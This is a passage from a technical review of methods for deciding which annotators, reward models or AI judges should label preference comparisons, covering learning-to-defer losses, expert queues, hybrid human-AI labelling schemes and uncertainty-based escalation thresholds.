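where p is each worker's accuracy. A crowd of guessers has a q of 0, and a crowd that is always right has a q of 1. To get the error rate on each task down to ε, a team needs a number of answers per task proportional to (1/q) × ln(1/ε). If everyone is right 75% of the time, q is 0.25. If everyone is right 60% of the time, q is 0.04, and the team needs about six times as many answers.

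They prove that this holds in the worst case even if the team uses earlier answers to decide which tasks to give the next worker. If the team combines the answers well, adaptive assignment can save at most a constant factor over a random assignment fixed in advance. That could still be a lot of money, but the factor doesn't grow as the team demands more accuracy.

The result assumes that all tasks are equally hard and need the same skill. It also assumes that workers never return, so a good worker has gone by the time a team identifies them. Karger and colleagues thought this realistic for Amazon Mechanical Turk, an open marketplace for small online tasks. They expected adaptive assignment to do much better when a team can identify workers and call on them again, as it can with specialists under contract.

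*Adaptive Task Assignment for Crowdsourced Classification* (Ho, Jabbari and Vaughan, 2013) drops the first assumption and keeps the second. Tasks come in several types, and a worker can be good at one type and bad at another. Each worker answers gold questions of every type on arrival, and the algorithm then picks that worker's tasks.

Their linear program minimizes the number of answers instead of maximizing accuracy. Every answer adds (2p − 1)² to its task's total, and each total has to reach 2 ln(1/ε). The algorithm gives each task a weight, its dual variable in the linear program, which is high for tasks that few people can do. When a worker arrives, the algorithm multiplies each task's weight by what the worker would add to its total, and assigns the tasks with the highest results, up to the worker's limit. It estimates the weights in advance from an extra sample of workers.

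The guarantee requires more annotators than necessary. For an error rate of 5%, the total has to reach 6, which takes 24 people who are each right 75% of the time, but a majority vote of nine such people is right 95% of the time. The rule also undervalues experts. A specialist who is right 90% of the time counts as much as 16 generalists who are each right 60% of the time, but it would take about 40 of these generalists to match the specialist by majority vote.

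Ho and colleagues compared their adaptive algorithm with Karger and colleagues' method in simulations with 1,000 tasks and 300 workers, plus 90 more workers to estimate the prices. The first simulations used tasks of a single type. When every worker was right 64% of the time, the adaptive algorithm did worse because it used answers on gold questions that couldn't help it choose between equally accurate workers. At 20 gold questions for each of the 390 workers, this took 7,800 answers out of a total of 10,000 to 30,000. When half the workers guessed and the other half were right 70% of the time, the adaptive algorithm did better because it stopped giving tasks to the guessers. Telling 70% accuracy from 50% reliably takes about 90 gold questions, so even rough estimates from 20 can be useful when the differences between workers are large.

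The second simulation had up to three types of task, and each worker was right 70% of the time on one type and guessed on the others. With three types, random assignment sends two-thirds of the questions to someone who is guessing. The error rate of random assignment rose quickly as the number of types grew, while the adaptive algorithm's rose much more slowly, even counting the extra gold questions it needed.

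Even if no annotator specializes, differences in task difficulty can affect how best to spend a budget. *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2016) found that adaptive assignment gains the most when some tasks are much harder than others, because a team can stop early on the easy ones and spend the savings on the rest.

### Queues for busy experts

The linear program assumes that the team has all its comparisons at the start. If they arrive over time, the physician may already have a backlog, and every new question lengthens it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for a language model that can answer questions or pass them to a pool of human experts. The model's confidence in each answer is the share of 20 attempts that agree with it.

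In their experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, an expert's review costs 0.25, and each waiting question costs 0.03 per round. The experts finish a question in 35% of rounds, and the queue holds at most eight. If waiting were free, the system should pass on any question that the model has less than a 75% chance of getting right. With waiting costs, the cutoff falls as the queue grows. For the last question in a run, it is

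1 − 0.25 − 0.03 × (questions waiting + 0.65) / 0.35

which gives these values:

| Questions already waiting | Ask an expert if the model's accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 6 | 18% |

Earlier in the run the cutoffs are lower still, because a question that joins the queue also delays the ones that come after it.

The model's accuracy at each level of confidence is unknown at first, and the system can estimate it only from the questions it sends for review. If a few unlucky reviews make the estimate too low, the system will keep requesting reviews and correct it. But if a few lucky ones make it too high, the system may stop requesting reviews and never correct the error. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm therefore uses the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence so far, which makes it request more reviews at the start and fewer as results come in.

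The tests used two mathematics datasets and one of medical exam questions, with two language models and 100,000 questions per run. A variant of the algorithm that was less cautious about sparse evidence had the lowest extra cost over a policy that knew the true accuracies, in all six combinations of dataset and model. On the medical questions, taking the model's confidence at face value led to 20 to 65 times as much extra cost. Even when all 20 attempts agreed, one model was right only 79% of the time and the other 68%. Ignoring the queue was also expensive whenever the experts couldn't keep up with the questions.

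The study assumes that experts are interchangeable and always right, and it deals with single answers instead of comparisons. Waiting also does little harm in a project that collects one fixed batch of labels, where a physician can work through a backlog over several weeks. It is a bigger problem when a developer alternates between labeling and training, because the model that wrote the two outputs may have been replaced by the time the physician compares them.

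## Training a router by learning to defer

The routers described so far choose annotators with a formula, which requires estimating inputs such as each annotator's β in each subject beforehand. Learning to defer instead trains a model to make the choice. For each input, the trained system either answers itself or passes the input to one of several experts. It can learn differences in competence that subject categories miss, such as a physician being good on drug doses but weak on eczema, if those differences appear in the training data.

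For comparison queries, the system is a reward model with a router attached, and the experts are the annotators. During label collection, the system "answers by itself" when the reward model is reliable enough on a pair that the team doesn't need to ask an annotator.

### The ideal rule

Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1, and each expert's fee is expressed on the same scale. Expert j has a chance aⱼ of picking the better output in a given pair and charges a fee cⱼ. The ideal rule is to choose the expert with the highest aⱼ − cⱼ and defer to them if that difference exceeds the reward model's chance of being right. Otherwise the model answers.

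Suppose a wrong label costs the team $50, and the reward model assigns a 70% probability that the first of two answers about a drug dose is better. The team can ask a generalist, a physician or a lawyer.

| Who answers | Chance of being right | Fee | Chance minus fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 70% | none | 0.70 |
| Generalist | 73% | $1 (0.02) | 0.71 |
| Physician | 95% | $7.50 (0.15) | 0.80 |
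| Lawyer | 62% | $7.50 (0.15) | 0.47 |

The system should ask the physician. If the physician charged $15, it should ask the generalist instead. If the reward model's confidence were 85%, the system should use the model's answer without asking either annotator, even though the physician would be more accurate.

Under this rule, the expert's answer replaces the model's instead of being combined with it. In a two-way comparison, this loses nothing if their errors are independent, because when they disagree, the system should use the answer more likely to be right. But the rule considers only one expert at a time. Like a system that looks only one answer ahead, it never pays for several generalists' answers when they are worth their cost only together.

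### From the rule to a trainable loss

Nobody knows aⱼ for each pair, so the system has to learn from examples, each containing two outputs, the right answer, and every expert's answer. The goal is to find weights that minimize the sum of the system's mistakes and fees, but Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) note that minimizing this loss directly is intractable for most kinds of model. The loss is also a poor fit for neural networks, which learn by measuring how the loss changes when each weight changes slightly. A slight change usually leaves every decision as it was, so the loss stays flat and gives the training algorithm no direction, then jumps when a decision flips.

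Researchers therefore minimize a surrogate loss, a smooth stand-in that leads to the same decisions. The standard surrogate treats "defer to expert j" as an extra answer. With three experts, the system produces five scores: one for each output and one for each expert. A softmax function converts the scores into shares, written q, that add up to 100%. The loss on one example is

−log q(right answer) − Σ log q(defer to j), summed over the experts who were right

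If the physician and the generalist picked the better output and the lawyer didn't, training raises the shares of the right answer, the physician and the generalist, so the shares of the wrong answer and the lawyer have to fall.

With enough data, each option's share becomes proportional to its chance of being right, so choosing the largest share follows the ideal rule. Researchers call a surrogate with this property consistent. In the example, ignoring fees, the chances are 0.70 and 0.30 for the two answers and 0.95, 0.73 and 0.62 for the experts, which add up to 3.30. The physician's share is 0.95 / 3.30, or 29%, and the first answer's is 21%. Consistency assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit them, so it doesn't show how well training works on a real dataset.

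Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced learning to defer in 2018 with a system that compared the model's confidence with a human's. As Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) recount in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, their loss was not consistent, and it needed accurate estimates of the human's uncertainty. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag found a consistent loss for a single expert by adding "defer" as an extra answer.

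In *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022) extended this loss to several experts and tested it on classifying galaxies, skin lesions and hate speech. They also derived a one-vs-all version, which makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each answer and each expert. In theory, this keeps errors in one expert's estimated accuracy from spreading to the other experts' estimates, as can happen with the softmax version, but in practice they found trade-offs between the two.

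### Training the model and the router together or separately

In one-stage training, the model and the router learn together from a single loss. In two-stage training, the team trains the model first, freezes it, and then fits a router that treats it as one more expert. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) points out that retraining a strong existing model alongside a router can be too expensive, and that the model's training data may be private.

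One-stage training helps a small model by letting it concentrate on the inputs it will keep and neglect those that experts will handle. Such neglect would harm a reward model, which has to score every output the language model writes during reinforcement learning, with no physician available to take over the medical ones. Two-stage training avoids this problem because training the router doesn't change the reward model.

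Some evidence favors training the classifier before adding the router. Bary and colleagues ran Verma and colleagues' method on HAM10000, a collection of 10,000 skin images, using three kinds of neural network. The system was right 84–86% of the time when it started with an untrained classifier and 89–90% of the time when it started with a trained one. Some of the gain may come from longer training, since the trained classifiers had 50 passes through the data before another 50 with the router. On a second dataset of everyday photographs, starting with a trained classifier made almost no difference.

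### Why more experts can make the system worse

Under the ideal rule, adding an expert can never make the system worse, because the system can ignore that expert. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that adding experts often does make the system worse when a team trains it with the standard loss.

They trace the problem to the shares. The chances of the possible answers add up to 1, but ten experts who are each right 80% of the time add 8, so the model's own answers get only 1/9 of the total. If the model is 90% sure of an answer, that answer's share is 10% and each expert's is 8.9%. The model should still answer by itself, but its ten-point lead over the experts has shrunk to about one point, and a small training error can reverse it. The gaps between the possible answers shrink in the same way, so the model also has trouble learning which answer is right. Liu,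 Cao and colleagues call this underfitting.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier et al., 2026) describes a related problem. When six of eight experts are right on an example, the standard loss gives that example seven times its weight in ordinary training. Examples that most experts get right tend to be easy, so training emphasizes them over the hard ones, where deciding whether to defer matters most.

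The remedy in *When More Experts Hurt* is called PiCCE, short for "pick the confident and correct expert". On each training example, PiCCE looks only at the experts who were right and rewards the one with the highest current score:

−log q(right answer) − log q(defer to the highest-scoring expert who was right)

If no expert was right, the loss has no second term. The model's own answers account for at least half of the total, however many experts there are. Picking the highest-scoring expert whether or not they were right would instead make the loss jump whenever the top expert changes from one who was right to one who was wrong.

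Liu, Cao and colleagues tested both losses on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, with simulated dog experts. Each expert was right 88% of the time on five breeds and 75% on other dogs, and guessed on everything else. They also used MiceBone, a set of 7,240 microscope images that eight professionals had labeled in full. The table shows the error rate of the whole system, averaged over three runs.

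| Loss | ImageNet, 4 experts | ImageNet, 20 experts | MiceBone, 2 experts | MiceBone, 8 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, softmax | 42.7% | 48.0% | 15.2% | 16.7% |
| Standard, one-vs-all | 45.8% | 66.6% | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| PiCCE, softmax | 42.1% | 41.3% | 15.2% | 13.4% |
| PiCCE, one-vs-all | 42.4% | 42.3% | 14.1% | 13.0% |

With eight human experts, the softmax version of PiCCE made about 50 fewer mistakes than the standard softmax loss on 1,543 test images. But on a set of colon tissue images, with two real pathologists and up to six simulated ones, its error rate still rose from 1.2% to 2.0% as the pool grew from two experts to eight, compared with a rise from 1.3% to 3.4% for the standard loss.

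The shared total can't fully explain the underfitting, because the one-vs-all version has no shared total and its error on ImageNet still rose the most. Another possible cause is that the predictions about experts and the model's own answers use the same neural network, and with twenty experts, the predictions about them may dominate its training.

### A separate output for each expert

Montreuil and colleagues argue that PiCCE creates a new problem. When several experts are right, it rewards only the current favorite and the others' shares fall, so a small early lead can become permanent. In their simulation with a rare specialist, a router trained with PiCCE never chose the specialist on examples that both the specialist and other experts got right.

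Their alternative gives the model's answers and each expert separate outputs. One output estimates which answer is right. For each expert, another output estimates the chance that this expert is right, between 0% and 100%, whatever the chances of the rest. The loss is

−log p(right answer) − (λ/J) × Σ [log uⱼ if expert j was right, log(1 − uⱼ) if not]

where p is the model's probability for an answer, uⱼ is the estimated chance that expert j is right, and J is the number of experts. Dividing by J stops a large pool from dominating the training, and λ sets how much the experts count overall. In the simulation with the rare specialist, this method chose the specialist 99.4% of the time.

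The method suits comparisons because, with two outputs to choose from, the first term is the usual loss for training a reward model. A team could keep its reward model and add one yes-or-no prediction per annotator. Because the estimates are probabilities, the team can subtract fees from them and apply the ideal rule directly.

Montreuil and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with simulated experts whose knowledge largely overlapped. With 32 experts, the system was right 91.9% of the time, compared with 90.8% for a classifier with no experts and 85.9% for PiCCE. PiCCE was the best method in Liu, Cao and colleagues' tests, but most of the experts there specialised in different breeds. Each group also found its own method to be the best, so a team should try both on annotators like its own.

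A test on forest survey data, with five previously trained models as the experts, was less encouraging. The system was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.9% for a classifier trained alone. But the system's own classifier was right 94.1% of the time, so deferring seems to have lowered the system's accuracy. Perfect routing would have beaten the best single expert by 9.8 points.

### Paying for the experts' answers

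All these losses require knowing whether each expert was right on each training example. If ten specialists each judged 10,000 comparisons at $7.50 an answer, the training data would cost $750,000, and a team that could afford that would have little need for a router.

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces the cost by asking at most one expert about each example. Its algorithm starts with thousands of candidate routers and discards those that do clearly worse than the best. For each example, it picks an expert at random and is more likely to ask that expert if the remaining routers disagree more about that expert on that example. To keep the estimates unbiased, an answer that had a one in ten chance of being requested counts ten times.

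On ten public datasets, the algorithm was about as accurate as a router trained on every expert's answers. It used roughly 35–40% as many answers on the datasets with two categories and under 30% on those with more. However, the researchers simulated one expert per category, so on a two-category dataset, asking one expert per example already halves the number of answers. Only the further drop from 50% to 35–40% comes from choosing which examples to ask about. The researchers did not compare their algorithm with the simpler approach of asking one random expert about every example.

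Counting some answers ten times also adds noise. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this for systems that can buy extra information for an expert. Even if the expert makes the same mistake every time, the estimated cost varies with the number of purchases that happen to go through.

Their solution relies on a reference expert whose answer is available for every example. The system learns the reference expert's error rate, and it learns two error rates for each paid option: one for examples the reference expert gets right and one for examples the reference expert gets wrong. Suppose a labeling team uses a generalist as the reference, and the generalist is wrong on 27% of medical comparisons. If a physician is wrong on 3% of the comparisons the generalist gets right and 10% of those the generalist gets wrong, the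 physician's overall error rate is 0.73 × 3% + 0.27 × 10%, or about 5%. Every comparison helps estimate the 27%, including those the physician never saw.

With separate outputs, the team has the even simpler option of leaving the physician's term out of the loss for any comparison the physician didn't answer. This works as long as the team chose whom to ask using only the prompt and the two outputs being compared, and the physician answered enough comparisons of every kind.

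### Deferral without training a router

Bary and colleagues use conformal prediction instead of training a router. This method turns a model's output into a set of plausible answers. They use the model's results on examples with known answers to set a cutoff, so that the set contains the right answer at least, say, 95% of the time. The system accepts the answer if the set has only one, and asks an expert if it has several.

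The system chooses the expert with the best record of distinguishing between the answers in the set. If the model can't tell whether a skin lesion is a melanoma or a harmless mole, the system picks the expert with the best record on those two, even if that expert is bad at recognizing other lesions. To add a new expert, the team only has to test them on a small set of examples.

The researchers compared this method with Verma and colleagues', starting from trained classifiers. CIFAR-10H is a set of photographs that 2,571 people labeled. The nine experts for the skin images were simulated. The ranges cover three kinds of neural network.

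| | CIFAR-10H, conformal | CIFAR-10H, trained router | Skin images, conformal | Skin images, trained router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.2–99.5% | 99.6% | 89.6–90.8% | 89.2–90.2% |
| Answers needed from each expert | 1,500 | 50,000 | 840 | 8,000 |
| Share of cases sent to experts | 49–64% | 100% | 32–39% | 7–15% |

On the skin images, the conformal method saved expert time in training but used two to five times as much afterwards. Bary and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10H it needs up to 91.3% fewer answers from each expert to match a router trained together with a new classifier. The same calculation gives 87% against the stronger version of the router, which starts from a trained classifier.

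The method loses most of its value for comparisons because a comparison has only two possible answers. Whenever the model is unsure, the prediction set contains both, and the best expert at distinguishing them is the one with the highest overall accuracy. Every uncertain question would therefore go to the same annotator, whether it was about medicine or law. A team could still use conformal prediction to decide when to ask an annotator, but would need each annotator's accuracy on each subject to decide which one to ask.

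### When one expert is usually best

If one expert is the best choice for most inputs, a router can do fairly well by always picking that expert, and training may never improve on this. Cortes and colleagues address this with MILD, a method that changes the loss to penalize the router more for ranking a rarely needed expert too low. MILD divides differences between the experts' scores by a number that grows with the cube root of how often each expert is the right choice. If one expert is the right choice eight times as often as another, the same scoring mistake adds about twice as much to the loss for the rarer expert.

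MILD consistently outperformed the standard two-stage method in tests on images. In one test, three simulated experts covered 70%, 20% and 10% of a set of house-number photographs. MILD had an error rate of 2.5%, compared with 4.7% for the standard method.

The most relevant test for comparisons used multiple-choice questions on mathematics and history from the MMLU benchmark. The experts were three versions of the language model Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion, 1.5 billion and 0.5 billion parameters. The largest was the right choice for 82% of questions. The standard method sent it 99.6% of them, while MILD sent it 83%. But the error rate fell only slightly, from 43.8% to 42.5%, and results varied by about eight points between runs. Although MILD sent about the right number of questions to the smaller models, it apparently chose the wrong ones.

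In another version of the test, the penalty for using the largest model was the same as for a wrong answer, and the penalty for using the smallest was a tenth of that. The standard method sent every question to the smallest model, for an average penalty of 0.928. MILD used all three models, with a reported average penalty of 0.813. According to the paper, the ideal router would send 31% of questions to the largest model, which lowers the penalty by 0.1 on each compared with the smallest model, and 12% to the middle one, which lowers it by 0.5 on each. That would only reduce the average to about 0.84, which is higher than MILD's reported result, so these figures can't all be right.

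### From known labels to preferences

Most of these experiments use classification, where each example has a known right answer that training uses to mark each expert right or wrong. Preference labels are judgments, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, so a team would need gold comparisons, and many more of them than it takes to estimate one accuracy per subject. Cortes and colleagues trained their MMLU router on 4,000 questions. At $7.50 an answer, 4,000 comparisons would cost $30,000 per specialist. A cheaper answer key, such as the majority vote of generalists, would mark the physician wrong whenever the physician was outvoted, and the router would learn to avoid the physician on those questions.

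In many of the experiments, expertise also depends on the correct label. An expert on terriers is good at exactly those photographs whose correct label is a terrier. In a comparison, the correct label is only "first" or "second", which is unrelated to fields of expertise such as medicine or law. The router has to recognize from the prompt and the outputs who is likely to be right, and there is much less evidence that it can. In the MMLU test, the letter of the right answer is likewise unrelated to which model will know it, and the gain in accuracy was small.

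The usual deferral loss also weights every mistake equally, even though preferring a dangerous dose to a safe one does far more harm than choosing the worse of two nearly identical answers. The general form of the loss allows a different penalty for each example, so a team with estimates of the reward gap could set the penalty for each mistake equal to the gap. The router would then reserve the physician for comparisons where a mistake would do more harm.

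*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) comes closest to routing comparisons in this way. It trains a router on preference pairs to predict which of several reward models will pick the preferred response. One part learns to rank the reward models from pairs on which two of them disagree, based on which was right. Another part predicts separately whether each model will be right, much like the separate outputs for each expert. Collecting every reward model's answer to every training pair costs little. The same is largely true of AI judges, but physicians' answers are expensive, so a router that includes physicians has to learn from far fewer answers.

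## Dividing comparisons between people and AI judges

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports a price of about 1.2 cents per judgment for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, in September 2026. The physician in the earlier examples charges $7.50, about 600 times as much. At these prices, a team will want an AI judge to label every comparison it can label well, and has to decide which ones still need a person.

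### Choosing the mix that trains the best model

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, make this decision for a whole dataset at once. They built their router, HyPER, with MultiPref, whose 10,000 or so comparisons each have labels from both crowdworkers and GPT-4. It works as follows:

1. Make many versions of the dataset. In each version, some comparisons keep the human label and the rest get GPT-4's.
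2. Train a reward model on each version and test it on RewardBench.
3. Describe each version by counting the comparisons of each kind that went to people, such as those with long prompts or very similar outputs.
4. Fit a quadratic regression that predicts the RewardBench score from these counts.
5. For a new dataset, generate many possible mixes, predict the score of each without training anything, and pick the best. People then label only the comparisons that this mix assigns to them.

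The quadratic form matters because adding human labels can raise the score up to a point and then lower it. Suppose the fitted curve is 70 + 12h − 10h², where h is the share of long-prompt comparisons that go to people. GPT-4 alone would score 70 and people alone 72, but sending 60% of these comparisons to people and the rest to GPT-4 would give a score of 73.6.

Reward models trained on HyPER's mixes did 7–13% better on RewardBench than those trained on only human or only AI labels. Miranda (2024) reports in *Hybrid preferences*, a blog post about the project, that a mix with about 37% human labels beat the fully human version of MultiPref. When the researchers used the reward models to pick the best of several responses on other benchmarks, the gain was 2–3%. This smaller gain is probably the better measure of the routing's value, because HyPER chose its mixes for their predicted RewardBench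 scores.

Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a person, while the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the AI judge.

### Accurate labels and good models

Most of the routers in earlier sections are designed to maximize the accuracy of each label or the information gained from each answer. HyPER is instead designed to improve the reward model trained on the full set of labels, which can mean choosing a less accurate annotator.

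Suppose an AI judge is right on 70% of a certain kind of comparison, and all its errors favor the longer answer. Generalists are right on 65%, but their errors are random. A router that maximizes label accuracy would choose the AI judge. A reward model trained on the judge's labels would learn to prefer longer answers, and adding more of those labels would not fix that. Random errors tend to cancel out, so a reward model trained on enough of the generalists' labels could become more accurate than both the generalists and the judge.

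HyPER can detect this kind of effect without anyone having to identify the bias, because it measures how well the trained models perform. Flaws in the test also affect its results. If RewardBench contains few medical questions, sending medical comparisons to people will have little effect on the score the regression predicts. And because HyPER only counts comparisons by type, it can't identify the particular comparisons that the AI judge got wrong.

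### Escalating when the model is unsure

Routing by uncertainty makes a separate decision for each comparison. A fast model judges the comparison first, and if its uncertainty is high, the system sends the comparison to a better annotator. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used this method during reinforcement learning, where a slow judge would hold up training. The fast model was an 8-billion-parameter reward model that reads both outputs and estimates the difference in their rewards. The better annotator was DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers.

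A model can be unsure because two outputs are about equally good or because it has seen few comparisons like this one. Xu, Lu and colleagues escalate only in the second case, since a stronger judge can't do much about a real tie. They convert each comparison into a vector φ and calculate

uncertainty = √(1 + λ × φᵀΣφ)

where the matrix Σ summarizes the training comparisons and λ sets the scale. The term φᵀΣφ is large for comparisons unlike those in the training data. It is almost the same quantity as the variance of the reward gap in the D-optimal rule for choosing questions.

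The table shows the combined system's accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder test in which the worse answer is sometimes better styled.

| Test | Share escalated | Escalating the most uncertain pairs | Escalating random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 24% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| | 43% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
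| | 11% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 27% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| | 44% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The effect on the final chatbot was small. Escalating 18% of pairs during training raised its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, from 28.1% to 29.8%. Escalating about as many pairs chosen at random gave 28.5%.

Xu, Lu and colleagues suggest that the same router could send uncertain pairs to people, but they didn't test this. People may not have DeepSeek-R1's advantage on those pairs, many of which were mathematics and coding problems.

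### RLTHF

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, designed their system for people. It looks for the AI judge's mistakes by checking which of its labels don't fit the pattern of the rest:

1. GPT-4o labels every comparison.
2. The system trains a reward model on these labels and uses it to score the same comparisons.
3. It ranks the comparisons by how far the winner's score, according to GPT-4o's label, exceeds the loser's.
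4. At the top of the ranking, where the reward model strongly agrees with the label, the system keeps the label. At the very bottom, where the two strongly disagree, it reverses the label without asking anyone. People judge the comparisons just above those.
5. It trains a new reward model on the people's answers, each repeated four times, and on the GPT-4o labels it trusts most. It leaves out many doubtful labels, then returns to step 2.

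Each round used human labels for about 1% of the dataset. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate, and the reward model reached 89.6% after people had supplied 6% of the labels. On the Reddit summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after people had supplied 7%. A small chatbot trained on the resulting labels for the Anthropic data beat its starting version 58% of the time, compared with 56% for one trained on all the human labels and 49% for one trained on GPT-4o's labels.

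The "human" answers in these experiments were existing labels from the two datasets, and the researchers had already altered many of them. They trained a reward model on the original human labels, reversed every label that conflicted with its predictions (25% in the Anthropic data and 20% in the summaries), and treated the resulting labels as correct. Some of the original labels were certainly wrong, and a chatbot trained on the altered ones did better. But labels changed to match one reward model's predictions are easier for another to learn, so real annotators' answers would probably have produced a smaller gain.

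The experiments also don't show that the gains came from choosing the right comparisons. When the researchers neither repeated the human answers nor left out doubtful labels, five rounds of targeted human labels raised accuracy on the Anthropic data only from 75.0% to 75.8%. With both steps, it reached 87.7%. The baseline that chose comparisons at random apparently used neither step, so its poor results are weak evidence against random choice.

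### Confident mistakes

An AI judge, like the generalists in the earlier fever example, may confidently prefer the answer with the wrong dose. Any system that escalates only uncertain comparisons will then accept the wrong label. In RLTHF, if the judge makes this mistake consistently, the reward model will learn it too and rank the wrong labels among the most trusted. People do check a sample from the top of the ranking, but it is under 0.1% of the data and is meant to catch gross misunderstandings of the task.

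Such mistakes can be common. The reward model in the study by Xu, Lu and colleagues was right only 44.9% of the time, worse than guessing, on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where style favors the worse answer. Escalating 44% of all pairs raised accuracy on that part to 65.3%, well short of DeepSeek-R1's 78.9% on the same pairs.

Newer judges also make confident errors. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 made 25–41% of its errors on comparisons with at least 90% confidence. If a team sent people only the comparisons on which GPT-6 was less confident than that, at least a quarter of its errors would never reach a person. Adding AI judges helps less than it seems to, because they share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

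A judge's stated confidence can even be higher when its predictions are worse. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) gave a GPT-5.6 model descriptions of 500 loaded three-sided dice and asked it to predict the results of 100 rolls. When the description contained no information about the bias, the model's average stated confidence was 91 out of 100. When the description revealed the bias and the predictions were almost perfect, its average confidence was 15. Sending experts the least confident predictions worked no better than choosing predictions at random. Lail tested only one model, and judging dice is unlike judging chatbots, but a team should still check whether a judge's stated confidence matches its accuracy before relying on it.

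Lail also separates a judge's ignorance from disagreement among experts, which more labels can't remove. In a test on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labeled by 100 people, escalating the items on which the judge was estimated to be most ignorant removed 83% more error than escalating those with the highest total uncertainty. But escalating the items with the fewest labels so far did about as well.

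### Using other models to find the mistakes

One way to catch confident mistakes is to use a signal that doesn't come from the judge itself. In *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a small language model labels the comparisons and three stronger ones predict where it will be wrong. If p is the small model's probability that the first output is better, and μ is the stronger models' average probability, the expected error of its label is

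μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

If the small model gives the first output a 50% chance of being preferred, the expected error is 0.25 whatever the stronger models predict. If it gives that output a 95% chance and the stronger models give it only 20%, the expected error is 0.72, so a person sees this comparison first. A rule based on the small model's uncertainty would put this comparison near the end of the queue.

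Ding and colleagues tested this on invented people with different tastes, using labels from existing datasets as the human answers. They compared chatbots trained on a mix of 20% human and 80% AI labels with chatbots trained on only human or only AI labels. Their method recovered 75–86% of the gap between all-AI and all-human labels, while choosing by the small model's own uncertainty recovered 40–49%. But the gap was small, and their method beat the next-best one by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on a 100-point measure of how well the chatbot predicted people's preferences.

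A team with access to stronger models could also have them label the comparisons, an option the main experiments didn't test. The method can't find a mistake that the stronger models make too.

Ding and colleagues also show that escalation can determine whose preferences a chatbot learns. They let the team give some people's preferences extra weight. When one tenth of the people got double weight, over a third of the human labels went to them, which left fewer for others whose preferences the small model predicted badly.

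### What current judges change

The three 2025 studies used AI judges that are now far behind the best: GPT-4 in HyPER, GPT-4o in RLTHF and DeepSeek-R1 in the work on uncertain reward models. HyPER's 37% and its finding about moderately complex prompts depend on how crowdworkers compared with GPT-4, and RLTHF's 6–7% depends on how many of GPT-4o's labels were wrong, and where. A team using a current judge would have to measure these again. The procedures don't depend on a particular judge, and Ding and colleagues' results with 2026 models also support choosing which comparisons to escalate rather than picking them at random.

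Li and colleagues tested a more recent system, although it escalates from one AI judge to another. The first judge, JEV, returns a verdict and a probability without explanation, and costs less than half a cent per hundred judgments. It came within three points of GPT-6 when the answer could be read directly from the text, as with chat quality or whether a claim matches a source. It trailed by 7 to 28 points when it had to work something out, as in mathematics, code or expert knowledge. Escalating 31% of 1,610 pairs to GPT-6 gave slightly higher accuracy than using GPT-6 for all of them, at 41% of the fee. On two new, harder sets of questions, the system had to escalate 74% to match GPT-6.

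These savings matter when a judge scores millions of outputs during training, but much less when a team labels a dataset once. GPT-6 could label 40,000 comparisons, about as many as HelpSteer3-Preference contains, for roughly $490, which would pay for 65 answers from the physician. Such a team should start with the best AI judge it can get and focus on deciding which comparisons to send to people.

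However good the judge becomes, questions about what a community finds offensive should still go to a sample of that community.

### Setting the threshold

If the AI judge's confidence were accurate, the team could take the threshold from the ideal rule in learning to defer. With the costs in the earlier example, the team would ask the physician whenever that confidence was below 80%. But the confidence often isn't accurate, so the team needs some comparisons with trusted answers to set the threshold.

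Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, give a rule for this. The team picks a maximum error rate α for the labels it accepts from the AI judge. It then ranks the trusted comparisons by the judge's uncertainty and finds the highest cutoff at which

errors among accepted labels ≤ α × number accepted − 1

If α is 10% and a cutoff accepts 200 of the trusted comparisons, at most 19 of those labels may be wrong. The −1 allows for an error on the next comparison. If new comparisons resemble the trusted ones, the error rate among accepted labels will be at most 10% on average.

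SCOPE measures uncertainty by showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the two probabilities that a given output is better. A judge that always gives a 90% chance to whichever output comes first will average 50% and count as undecided.

At α = 10%, the judge Llama 3.1 70B kept 94% of the comparisons on RewardBench but only 58% on Chatbot Arena and 54% on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations. Tightening the limit to 5% cut the MT-Bench share to 7%. Llama 3.1 is an old model, and a current one should keep more.

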